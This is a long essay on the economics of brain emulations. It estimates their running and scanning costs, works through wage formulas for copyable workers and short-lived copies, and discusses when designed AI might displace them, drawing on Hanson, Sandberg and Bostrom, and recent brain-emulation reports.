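# Brain emulations as a labour force: wages, speed, and how long before AI displaces them

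## What a brain emulation is and why copying changes a labour market

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Older authors call it an upload. Nobody has built one. Ems interest economists because they could hold jobs, and because anyone with an em's file and enough hardware could copy it. A firm that needed a thousand accountants could train one em and copy her 999 times, which no employer has ever been able to do with human workers.

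*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the usual account of the technology, which is to scan one person's brain in fine detail and build software from the scan that behaves essentially as the original did. It distinguishes this from simulation, which matches a system's outward results by whatever means. An emulation gets the same results by reproducing the internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

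Much of a skilled worker's value to an employer lies in handling cases that nobody wrote down in advance, and a copy of the worker's past output may be no help with those. Because brains are noisy, Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an em stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original person, not that it match that person thought for thought. Two copies of the same em will diverge as soon as their experiences differ.

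### Copying a mind without understanding it

The economist Robin Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, lists three technologies that brain emulation needs. The first is scanning detailed enough to show the connections between cells and some of their chemistry. The second is a model of each type of brain cell that describes how incoming signals change the cell's internal state and what signals it then sends out. The third is a great deal of cheap, fast, parallel computing. Engineers would use the scan to learn which cells a brain has and how they connect. They would then assign each cell its model, connect the models in the same pattern, and have the computer calculate what the whole network does from moment to moment.

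Even a good scan would not make the cell models unnecessary, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a piece on recent fruit-fly demonstrations. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but it leaves out the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron, all of which a working model needs. Scanning and cell modelling are both at an early stage. The largest complete wiring map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, is of a fruit fly.

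The list deliberately omits a theory of how brains think. In *If Uploads Come First*, the essay that began this line of work, Hanson (1994) compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of cells and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly hypothesised that a complete database of the parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes state, should be enough. Someone could have both without knowing how the parts produce intelligence.

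I think "hypothesis" is the right word.

Emulating a brain requires knowing how its parts work, and neuroscientists only partly understand them. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once may all matter.

Because its builders would not understand how the brain works, Hanson treats the early em as an opaque box that an employer uses whole or not at all. No one can merge two copies whose lives have diverged, or extract the part of a musician that plays music. An em therefore arrives with the original's habits, moods and need for sleep. In *The Age of Em*, the book-length version of the scenario, Hanson (2016) also expects an em's mind to grow inflexible, so that after a few centuries of experience it can no longer compete with younger ems. These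 limits make forecasting easier, because economists already know a good deal about how people respond to pay, rivals and deadlines, whereas a machine designed from scratch could have almost any abilities and motives.

### Three differences from a human worker

Most importantly, an employer can copy an em that is already trained. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and often several more to train, whereas a copied em has the original's skills as soon as it starts running. A firm therefore pays for training only once. Ten years of training, spread over a million copies, comes to about five minutes per copy.

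When demand for a skill jumps today, pay rises and stays high for years because new people have to learn the trade. In an em economy, extra copies could meet the demand as fast as manufacturers could supply hardware to run them. In his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson writes total labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines able to stand in for humans. H grows by one or two per cent a year regardless of what employers want, while U grows as fast as investors find the machines worth buying. Once U is large, hardware is the scarce resource, and workers' bargaining position changes accordingly.

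Copying also changes who does the work. When copies of the best accountant are plentiful, a firm has little reason to hire the second-best. Hanson expects about a thousand copy clans, each consisting of all the copies descended from one scanned person, to earn most of the wages.

Unlike humans, ems can also run at different speeds. A computer with more parallel hardware can step through the same brain model faster, and Hanson assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Running an em a thousand times faster would then cost a thousand times as much per hour of real time, but about the same per thought.

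Finally, an operator can save an em or end it. A saved copy serves as a backup in case of an accident, and as a rested worker whom a firm can start again every morning. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that is made for one short task and then ended. In his example, a plumber splits into a thousand copies at the start of the day. Each copy does a two-hour job, then 999 of them end and the remaining one takes the rest of the day off. The plumber remembers working only two hours a day, but 2,000 of the 2,022 hours that the copies run each day, or about 99%, are work. Many people would refuse such an arrangement, but Hanson argues that some would see a spur's end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, and that those people would supply most of the copies.

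Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* lists the lack of a natural body as a separate difference between ems and humans. An em needs no food, catches no diseases and can live in a virtual penthouse. This matters for a labour market mainly because an em needs so little to live on.

### Clock time and subjective time

Once workers run at different speeds, "an hour" is ambiguous. Clock time is time as people measure it in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of experience an em goes through, counted in the hours a human brain would need for it. The speed factor, k, is the ratio of the two:

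k = subjective time ÷ clock time

A human has k = 1. An em with k = 16 does an eight-hour day's work in half an hour and lives through a year in about 23 days. k can also be less than one. Hanson suggests running retired ems at a thousandth of their working speed, which is very cheap. If such an em had worked at human speed, one day of retirement as it experiences it would take nearly three calendar years.

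Many errors about ems come from confusing clock time with subjective time. Hardware rental, interest and economic growth run on clock time, while fatigue, training and ageing run on subjective time. A wage can be quoted in either, and the two figures differ enormously when an em runs at high speed.

The definition uses the word "experience" without assuming that an em feels anything. Subjective time measures how much brain activity the computer has worked through, which is the same either way. Hanson noted in 1994 that some people would doubt that an upload feels anything, but that it must act as if it does, since it acts like the original. A study of wages needs only that behaviour, because employers will have to deal with an em that bargains, tires, resents its boss and perhaps refuses to be copied. The economics leaves open whether ems are conscious, though the answer matters a great deal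 to whether an em economy would be a good thing.

### From the 1994 essay to The Age of Em

The 1994 essay, published in the magazine *Extropy*, already contained most of the argument. Ems would multiply as fast as somebody could finance their hardware, wages would fall, total wealth would rise, and those most willing to be copied would come to make up the em population. The 1998 paper put the economics into a standard growth model. In it, human wages rise while computers do only a few jobs. Once machines can replace people, wages fall with the price of computers, and growth speeds up about tenfold. Hanson named uploading and artificial intelligence as two routes to such machines, and his equations apply to both.

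*The Age of Em* is far more specific, and describes even the cooling pipes and swearing of a society of ems. Most wages in that society are close to the cost of hardware, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In his 2012 talk, he defends this assumption on the grounds that economists predict such markets best, and says that he is not arguing against regulation.

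The book and the 1994 essay both assume that ems arrive before general AI. Designed AI is AI that people program or train rather than copy from a scanned brain. General AI is designed AI that can do nearly all human mental work at a competitive cost. The assumption was reasonable in 1994, since moving a mind onto a computer might well prove easier than writing one. The book assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities.

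AI progress by late 2026 has put the premise that ems will come first in serious doubt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) interviews two forecasters, and even the more cautious one has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Hanson's book allowed perhaps a century for cheap ems to arrive. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that ems could still find plenty of work alongside advanced software. But a forecast of an em labour market is now best read as an account of what would follow if ems did come first. The reasoning about wages depends less on that premise, because it applies to any worker whom a firm can copy cheaply, while the reasoning about sleep, spurs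 and clans applies only to ems.

### What a forecaster has to estimate

The forecast breaks down into eight estimates, most of which draw on earlier ones:

1. The cost of an em, which includes scanning and training (paid once) and hardware, energy and upkeep (paid for as long as it runs).
2. The em subsistence wage, meaning the lowest pay that covers the hardware, energy and upkeep an em needs to keep working, and how near to it competition would push actual pay.
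3. Whether anything would hold wages above that level, such as law, collective bargaining or a shortage of people willing to be copied.
4. The doubling time of the economy, which is the clock time in which total output doubles, and the income left to humans.
5. The speed factor at which it pays to run an em in a given job.
6. The number of researcher-years that cheap copies would add, a researcher-year being one subjective year of one researcher's work, and how much faster research would go as a result.
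7. The clock date at which general AI takes over the ems' work. This closes the em era, the period in which ems do most paid work.
8. The length of the em era in subjective time, found by multiplying its clock length by k.

The sixth and seventh estimates are unfavourable to the ems. If cheap copies speed up research, they also speed up AI research, and so AI replaces them sooner.

Suppose, in round numbers, that an em costs $1 per hour of its own experience, works two of every three hours it runs, lives in an economy that doubles monthly, and typically runs at 1,200 times human speed (k = 1,200). The speed and doubling time are close to Hanson's guesses of about a thousand times human speed and a few weeks. His guess of a twelve-hour subjective working day would put the share of time worked at one half. Spurs raise that share because they can end before they need to sleep.

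At k = 1,200, this illustrative em lives through fifty days in every clock hour, at a cost of $1,200. Its economy doubles every clock month, which the em experiences as a hundred years. The present world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so growth would feel several times slower to the em than it does to people now.

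## Estimating what it costs to create and run an emulated worker

Scanning a brain and fitting a working model to the scan are one-off costs, while every copy needs processors, memory, storage, electricity and cooling for as long as it runs. The running cost therefore matters most for an emulated worker's wage.

Nobody knows the cost of creating or running an emulated worker to within a factor of a thousand, mainly because neuroscientists don't yet know how much biological detail a working emulation needs.

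### Running cost at different levels of detail

In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model running at human speed would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on what the model includes. Hanson's assumption is at the bottom of that range.

The simplest common model of a neuron treats it as a single point that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, that is between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per second, which is close to Hanson's figure. Equations that describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane can take a thousand operations per millisecond, or about 10^17 per second for the whole brain.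 Dividing each neuron into compartments, so that its branches and body can behave differently, multiplies the number of operations again.

Synapses usually take more computation to simulate than neurons because the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion of them. A conventional simulation updates each one every tenth of a millisecond. Even at one operation per update, that is 10^18 to 10^19 operations per second. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, online edition) gives about 10^19 for a human-scale model. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could cut the work a hundredfold or more, so part of the range of estimates reflects programming methods rather than biology.

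The best measurement of a much more detailed model comes from a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which a Japanese and American team presented in November 2025. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, as Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire. Fugaku can perform 442 × 10^15 operations per second, so running the simulation in real time would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. The human cortex has some 21 billion neurons, roughly 2,000 times as many as the mouse's, so a simulation at the same level of detail would take about 3 × 10^22 operations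 per second for the cortex alone.

To turn these numbers into dollars, a forecaster needs a price for computing. Zanichelli and colleagues cite $600 million as the typical cost of a leading supercomputer, and 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second for El Capitan, one of the fastest. Spread over five years, $600 million is about $13,700 an hour. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, which adds $3,000 an hour if electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $16,700 an hour works out at roughly $10 an hour for every 10^15 operations per second. The purchase price dates from 2023, and chips designed for AI do less precise arithmetic more cheaply, so the true figure today could be several times lower. That hardly matters next to the differences between levels of detail:

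| What the model includes | Operations per second | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's 1994 assumption (also the bottom of the 2008 range) | 10^15 | $10 |
| Ion-flow equations for every neuron, with no synapses | 10^17 | $1,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' human-scale estimate | 10^19 | $100,000 |
| The Fugaku level of detail, scaled to a human cortex | 3 × 10^22 | $300 million |
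| The top of the 2008 range | 10^30 | $10 quadrillion |

The costs span fifteen orders of magnitude. At the high end, one hour of one worker's time would cost more than fifty times the world's annual output. The illustrative em costs $1 per subjective hour, a tenth of the lowest cost, in the first row.

A row near the top of the table may not be good enough. The models whose costs Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their full report leave out the lasting synaptic changes that underlie learning, so an em built from one could not form new memories. It might be able to answer a question about contract law, but it could not remember the client, and few employers would pay much for that. Adding long-term learning would raise the cost above $100,000 by an unknown amount.

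Estimates by the same researchers for the same animal also vary a good deal. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 10^14 operations per second, and the online edition gives 5 to 10 × 10^15. The lower figure is roughly what the report's estimate of computation per neuron implies without counting synapses.

### Memory, data movement and electricity

A computer running a brain emulation has to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse in fast memory, and at present prices that memory can cost more than the computation. Most rough estimates count only operations per second, because those figures are easy to look up.

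Hanson's 10^15 bits per em are 125 terabytes. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold only 43 ems, though its processors could run 1,740. Dividing the machine's hourly cost by 43 gives about $390 per subjective hour, compared with $10 if processing speed were the only limit. A computer built for ems would have a different balance of memory and processors, so the cost is probably below $390, though certainly above $10.

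Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory. At El Capitan's prices, a machine with that much memory costs $3,000 to $9,000 an hour, far less than the $100,000 for arithmetic. But if better software cut the arithmetic a hundredfold, to $1,000, memory would become the larger expense, and further savings on arithmetic would do little to reduce the total. Memory also costs the same per clock hour however slowly the em thinks, so the cost of running an em doesn't simply rise in proportion to its speed.

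The processors must also exchange data, and they spend much of their time waiting for it, which adds a cost that forecasters miss if they count only operations. In one of the largest simulations so far, Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion simple, point-like neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so each simulated hour used between 0.9 million and 1.7 million processor-hours. Even at an assumed $1 per processor-hour, a simulated hour would cost around a million dollars, and this model's neurons belong near the top of the table. Better software would help, since neuroscientists have only recently begun to use large clusters of graphics processors.

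Electricity also sets a minimum cost. At El Capitan's efficiency, 10^15 operations per second take about 17 kilowatts, which costs $1.70 an hour and exceeds the illustrative em's entire budget. At 10^19 operations per second, one em would draw about 170 megawatts, and a cooling system would have to remove nearly all of that as heat. This fits the Allen Institute's view, in a May 2026 article, that emulating a human brain would take roughly an entire data centre. Hanson assumed far lower energy costs because he was imagining nanomechanical computers, which nobody has built and which would store and process information with moving parts the size of molecules. In his 1994 essay, an em running 260 times faster than a human uses 16 watts.

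### Whether hardware prices will keep falling

Forecasts of cheap ems depend on the price of computing continuing to fall, as it has for decades. If the human-scale estimate of 10^19 operations per second is right, that price would have to fall 100,000-fold to bring the cost down from $100,000 to the illustrative $1.

How long that takes depends on which part of the computer is the bottleneck. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processor performance has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. If prices fell at the same rates, a 100,000-fold improvement would take 21 years for processors, 49 years for memory speed and 68 years for the links. These estimates are rough because the trends are in performance, not price. Still, a forecaster who extrapolates from processor speed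 alone could be wrong by decades.

Hardware prices can also rise. Memory became more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. Ems would need the same kinds of chips, so their owners would be bidding against AI companies and each other. If an em earns more than its hardware costs, investors will want to run more ems, and hardware prices will climb until factories catch up with demand. A forecast of an em's running cost should therefore use the price of hardware in a world that already contains many ems, which may be well above the price when the first one starts work.

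### Cheap simulations that are not emulations

Existing brain models are not emulations, so scaling up the cost of running one to the number of neurons in a human brain does not give the cost of running an emulation.

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that finds food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than its chief executive, who appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The team connected an existing brain model, with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses, to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes events such as the taste of sugar to the brain model. It then reads the activity of a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly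 has more than a thousand) and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move.

A sweet taste activates sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the fly's mapped connections to neurons that start feeding. But the brain model does not produce the walking, and the team set by hand how strongly each command affects the body. Simulated vision had little influence on what the fly did. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

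The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body this capable could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. Eon could easily test this by scrambling the wiring and running the fly again, but its account reports no such comparison. Earlier work on the brain model alone is better evidence that the wiring matters, because the model correctly predicted how neurons involved in feeding and grooming respond. The foundation also wants researchers to check whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a living fly. That standard may be too strict for an em meant to do a job, since an employer cares mainly about behaviour. But the em would also need to behave correctly in situations that nobody tested, and a few set tasks in a simple virtual world are poor evidence that it would.

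A model the size of a fly's brain fits on a single graphics processor, so running it costs very little. Researchers lack the biological knowledge the model needs, and a bigger computer would not supply it.

Spending far more on computing does not solve the problem either. The Fugaku simulation used one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but its synapses do not change with experience, it leaves out the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and its sensory input is crude. On Neulite's *Publication* page, the simulator's developers also describe the neuron model as "perisomatic", which usually means that only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, while the branches conduct passively. Arkhipov himself told GeekWire that getting a brain model to run on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The simulation is good evidence that computers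 can handle this much detail, but not that the result would behave like a mouse, let alone do an accountant's job.

### The cost of the first copy

The missing biological knowledge has to come from scanning and recording brains, and these make up most of the cost of creating an em.

Mapping the brain has the clearest prices. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to about $100. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the same research, gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a complete mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.20 per neuron. It also projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would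 bring the human map within the $100 billion threshold.

A dollar per neuron looks optimistic for a human brain, though not absurd. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of fish or flies, and people still have to correct the software's tracings of them. Correcting the local branches of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. An AI system called PATHFINDER sped up this work 84-fold on high-quality images, which would cut the cost to about $5. Imaging is another obstacle, since scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The raw images would fill at least two zettabytes, an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression can shrink them up to 128-fold.

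The $100 billion buys only a map of the brain, without the behaviour of each neuron. The direct way to learn how the neurons behave is to record their activity in a living brain, which has to happen before scanning because scanning destroys the brain. No one has yet recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any organism. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in a roundworm. In human patients, the best probes record around a hundred neurons at a time out of 86 billion, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete human recordings will never be feasible.

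Engineers would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and chemistry. There is some hope of doing this, because a 2021 study of mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But nobody has made such inferences work for an entire brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the cost of fitting a model. The first attempts would probably fail, and their funders would have to pay for those too.

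Emulating smaller animals is a cheaper way to learn which biological details matter. The same three-page summary puts a complete emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's article gives three to eight years for emulating a fly or a larval zebrafish and a few decades for a human. A successful fly emulation would show which details its builders could leave out, and that would narrow the range of estimated running costs far more than a better forecast of chip prices could.

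A very expensive first em becomes affordable only when its cost is spread over a great many copies. Suppose creating one em costs $100 billion and each copy runs for ten subjective years. Spread over a million copies, the creation cost is about $1.14 per subjective hour, slightly more than the illustrative em's whole running cost. Spread over a billion copies, it is about a tenth of a cent. The common shortcut of ignoring the creation cost is therefore safe only for very large copy clans. Investors also have to pay for the scan before they know whether anyone will hire the copies.

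Hanson expected a new copy to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The scan is harder to finance because no single copy is responsible for it. Training costs have the same problem, and Hanson compares them to the costs of software. A software company spends heavily on the first copy, then sells each further copy for much more than it costs to make. The owners of a scan could do the same only if they could stop others from undercutting them with pirated copies or a rival em who does the job equally well.

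## Working out the wage of a worker who can be copied

An em's running cost is the lowest price anyone could charge for its work without losing money. How close its wage comes to that cost depends on who agrees to make copies, who pays for them and when the copying stops. Hanson worked through these questions in 1994 using the example of a contract lawyer, and his later versions mostly add detail.

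### When a worker agrees to a copy

Suppose an em who practises contract law doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy starts without them. Hanson thinks she might reasonably agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. For its life to be worth living, the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

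If lawyers earn well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware instead of receiving it as a gift, and still prefer existing in debt to not existing. The lender might be the original lawyer or an outside investor, and might take a share of the copy's earnings instead of fixed repayments. To discourage default, lenders could refuse any em whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole copy clan at once. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that most of his predictions hold whether copies start with a gift or a loan.

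A real lawyer might enjoy the company of her copies, but she would probably dislike the competition, since each new lawyer lowers the others' fees. Taking both into account, she would have a lowest expected income at which she would still agree to one more copy. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she keeps agreeing and lenders keep lending. Each copy adds to the supply of legal labour, so pay falls until it reaches her minimum.

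The illustrative em costs $1 per subjective hour and works two of every three hours it runs, so its em subsistence wage, the pay that covers its hardware, is $1.50 per hour worked. Suppose the em is a lawyer, human lawyers charge $100 an hour, and she wants 50 cents an hour above subsistence, which makes her minimum $2. The first copy can earn $100, keep $2 and offer the other $98 to whoever finances it. Lenders would fund many copies on those terms, and the fee would fall as the copies compete for work. A new copy can still offer lenders $18 when the fee is $20 and $1 when it is $3, but at $2 it has nothing left to offer, so copying stops.

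This assumes that anyone can rent more hardware at $1 an hour. Until factories catch up with demand, the rent will be higher. Legal fees will stay high too, but most of the money will go to the owners of the hardware rather than to the lawyers.

### Why a few willing people set the price

In a human labour market, most people's refusal to work for bare subsistence keeps wages up. One person willing to practise law for $2 an hour can fill only one job, which leaves other lawyers' fees unchanged. But an em willing to work for that wage can be copied to fill every job in the trade, so pay falls to about the lowest wage that any one capable lawyer will accept, even if the others would refuse it. By then the trade has more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

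Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. The number need not be large. Suppose one person in a million could do a certain job about as well as anyone alive, and only one in a thousand of those people would accept life as a low-paid em. Eight of the world's eight billion people would then meet both conditions.

Some people might go further and offer themselves as what Hanson calls open-source ems, whom anyone may copy and use for almost any task, paying only for the hardware. Other workers could then charge extra only for what they do better. If an open-source em costs $1.50 per hour worked and a rival does the same job 10% faster, a customer should pay the rival at most $1.65 per hour.

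High pay in one trade also draws in ems from others. Where no em has the right training, a copy can borrow the money to learn the trade, and will if the expected wage covers that cost as well as its minimum. Ems would enter some trades more slowly. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because early ems would lack good bodies. Workers learn most jobs by watching co-workers, who at first would nearly all be humans working at human speed. Hanson also thought that a large clan might do badly at creative work, since its members think alike. That similarity may be an advantage in contract law, because a client who liked one copy knows what to expect from the next.

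Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan finds much of *The Age of Em* overconfident but accepts this part of it. On Econlib he calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it finally applies once people can copy minds like software. Output has grown faster than the human population since industrialisation, but an em population could grow faster than output. In the passage Caplan quotes from the book, the result depends on enough ems being willing to copy themselves and on ems not having organised to avoid competing. Cartels or laws that broke either condition could keep wages up.

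### The wage formula

Hanson later gave a formula for the wage in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Competition, he said, should push pay in each type of job down to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Per hour worked, that is:

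w = h/u + T/(N × L) + p

Here h is the cost of each subjective hour the em runs, and u is the share of those hours it spends working. T is the cost of training one em, N is the number of trained copies, and L is the number of hours each copy works before it ends or retires. The last term, p, is the premium for competition.

**Hardware.** For the illustrative em, h is $1 and u is two-thirds, which gives $1.50.

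**Training.** Suppose training costs $1 million and each copy works 20,000 hours. Training then adds $50 to the hourly wage if there is one copy, $5 if there are ten, and 5 cents if there are 1,000. Interest on the training loan hardly matters, because the career takes so little clock time. Those 20,000 hours of work take 30,000 hours of running time, which is 25 clock hours at 1,200 times human speed. Even if interest kept pace with an economy that doubles monthly, the debt would grow by only about 2.4% in that time.

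A clan with no rival can charge nearly as much as the work is worth to the customer. A second clan would undercut it, but must pay for its own training before it knows whether it will get any work. Suppose two clans each spend $1 million on training, and each has an even chance of winning all 1,000 jobs. The winner has to earn back $2 million for the gamble to be worth taking, which adds another 5 cents an hour.

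Comparing abilities gives about the same premium. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates from the spread of human wages that the best person in the world at a task is a little over 3% more productive than the second best. If clans differ by as much, the best clan can charge about 3% more than its nearest rival without losing customers, which is again about 5 cents on a wage of $1.55. Both calculations are rough, but the premium would have to be more than thirty times larger to double the wage.

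The illustrative em therefore earns $1.50 + $0.05 + $0.05 = $1.60 per hour worked.

Hanson's own estimate in the book is looser. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once there are 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. The illustrative em could then earn up to about $6 per hour worked.

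The formula leaves out the cost of creating the first copy, which is negligible only for a very large clan. A $100 billion cost spread over 1,000 copies would add $5,000 an hour to the wage in this example. A clan can therefore afford to put just 1,000 members into contract law only if it has far more in other trades.

Under this formula, an em earns very little extra for talent. Gifted lawyers are well paid today partly because they are scarce, but a firm could have as many copies of a gifted em as of any other. A lawyer em's pay would still have to cover her training, which in the example adds 5 cents an hour compared with an em who needed none. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. The most expensive workers would be those with costly training and few copies to share the cost, such as the only ten specialists in an obscure machine.

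#### Whether copies would undercut their own clan

The training term is open to a serious objection. Once a clan has paid for training, the money is spent and every copy has the skill, so an em who would otherwise be switched off has good reason to work for just the cost of its hardware and leave the clan with the loss. A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised this with Hanson, arguing that a single defector would wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson replied that copies would sign contracts giving the clan a share of their wages, and so could not accept subsistence pay. He added that clans that failed to recover their training costs would go bankrupt, leaving only those that did. The commenter answered that the contracts would still have to be enforced, and that an em facing deletion has little to lose by breaking one.

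In a trade with thousands of copies, the dispute is over a few cents. It matters much more for rare skills, where the cost of training makes up most of the wage. Even then, undercutting could not hold wages at the cost of hardware for long. Investors who expected to lose their money would stop paying for training, and as the old skills went out of date, employers would have to raise pay to get new ones. Widespread undercutting would probably lead to a shortage of specialists rather than permanently low wages for them.

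#### Whether anyone would hire an em at that wage

The formula gives the price of an em's work, which may be more than any employer would pay. An em costs the same as an equally good human at $30 an hour if its hardware costs about $20 per subjective hour, assuming as before that it works two of every three hours and that training costs are negligible. At Zanichelli and colleagues' human-scale estimate of about $100,000 an hour, nobody would hire one. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson tells the bioethicist James Hughes that his main claim was that uploads would be much cheaper than humans, not more capable. His example there is an unregulated wage of $1 a year, whereas the illustrative em's hardware costs nearly $9,000 for each year it experiences.

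### Cutting out the unpaid hours

An employer's pay has to cover an em's hardware even while the em sleeps, so the cheapest worker is one who hardly ever sleeps. In the io9 interview, Hanson compares an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen with a copy who works eight hours and then ends. Per hour of work, the short-lived copy uses a third as much hardware as the em who rests, and half as much as an em who works twelve hours a day.

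| Working pattern | Hours run per hour worked | Hardware cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works 8 hours, rests 16 | 3 | $3.00 |
| Works 12 hours, rests 12 | 2 | $2.00 |
| The illustrative em | 1.5 | $1.50 |
| Hanson's plumber and his thousand copies | 1.01 | $1.01 |

The illustrative figure fits a workforce in which spurs account for a third of the hours run and ems working twelve-hour days account for the rest. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, so $1.50 may be too high.

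An employer can save much the same amount by reusing one rested worker. Slate Star Codex imagines a hospital that saves a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep. The surgeon works until she tires and finishes her current operation. The hospital then deletes her and starts again from the saved copy, so it pays for only one night's sleep. In the review's variant of the plumber's arrangement, the original plumber spends every day on holiday so that the copies made each morning start work cheerful.

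Even short breaks cost money. The book, as quoted in the review, estimates that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work and that rest restores about 1% per minute, so roughly a tenth of a working day has to go on breaks. A spur made for a one-hour task can end before it needs a break.

Ending a copy also erases whatever it learned, so on her thousandth day the hospital's surgeon has no memory of the previous 999. When a reader asked on Econlib (2016) why anyone would keep an em running after it had finished a task, Hanson answered that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. In the table, a spur costs about $1 per hour worked, about half as much as an em on twelve-hour days, so the em is the better buy only if its extra experience makes it at least twice as productive. Experience might well do that for an account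 manager, whose clients expect her to remember them, but probably not for a plumber who unblocks a different drain every two hours.

Competition would pass most of these savings on to customers. If rivals use spurs at about $1 an hour, an em who insists on sleeping has to charge more and will find work only in jobs where experience matters.

#### What it would cost to retire a spur

Slow retirement, the alternative to ending a copy, looks affordable for a worker with a full career. The illustrative em would cost $1.20 per clock hour to run at a thousandth of its working speed. If investments doubled every month along with the economy and hardware prices stayed constant, a fund of about $1,260 would pay for that indefinitely. Spread over 20,000 hours of work, the fund adds about 6 cents to the hourly wage.

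A spur that works for only two hours has to earn the same retirement fund in that time, which adds about $630 to its hourly wage. Running retired spurs more slowly would cost less, but only up to a point, because memory costs the same at any speed. Most spurs would therefore have to end, or retire at a speed so slow that almost nothing would happen to them.

### Who would end up doing the work

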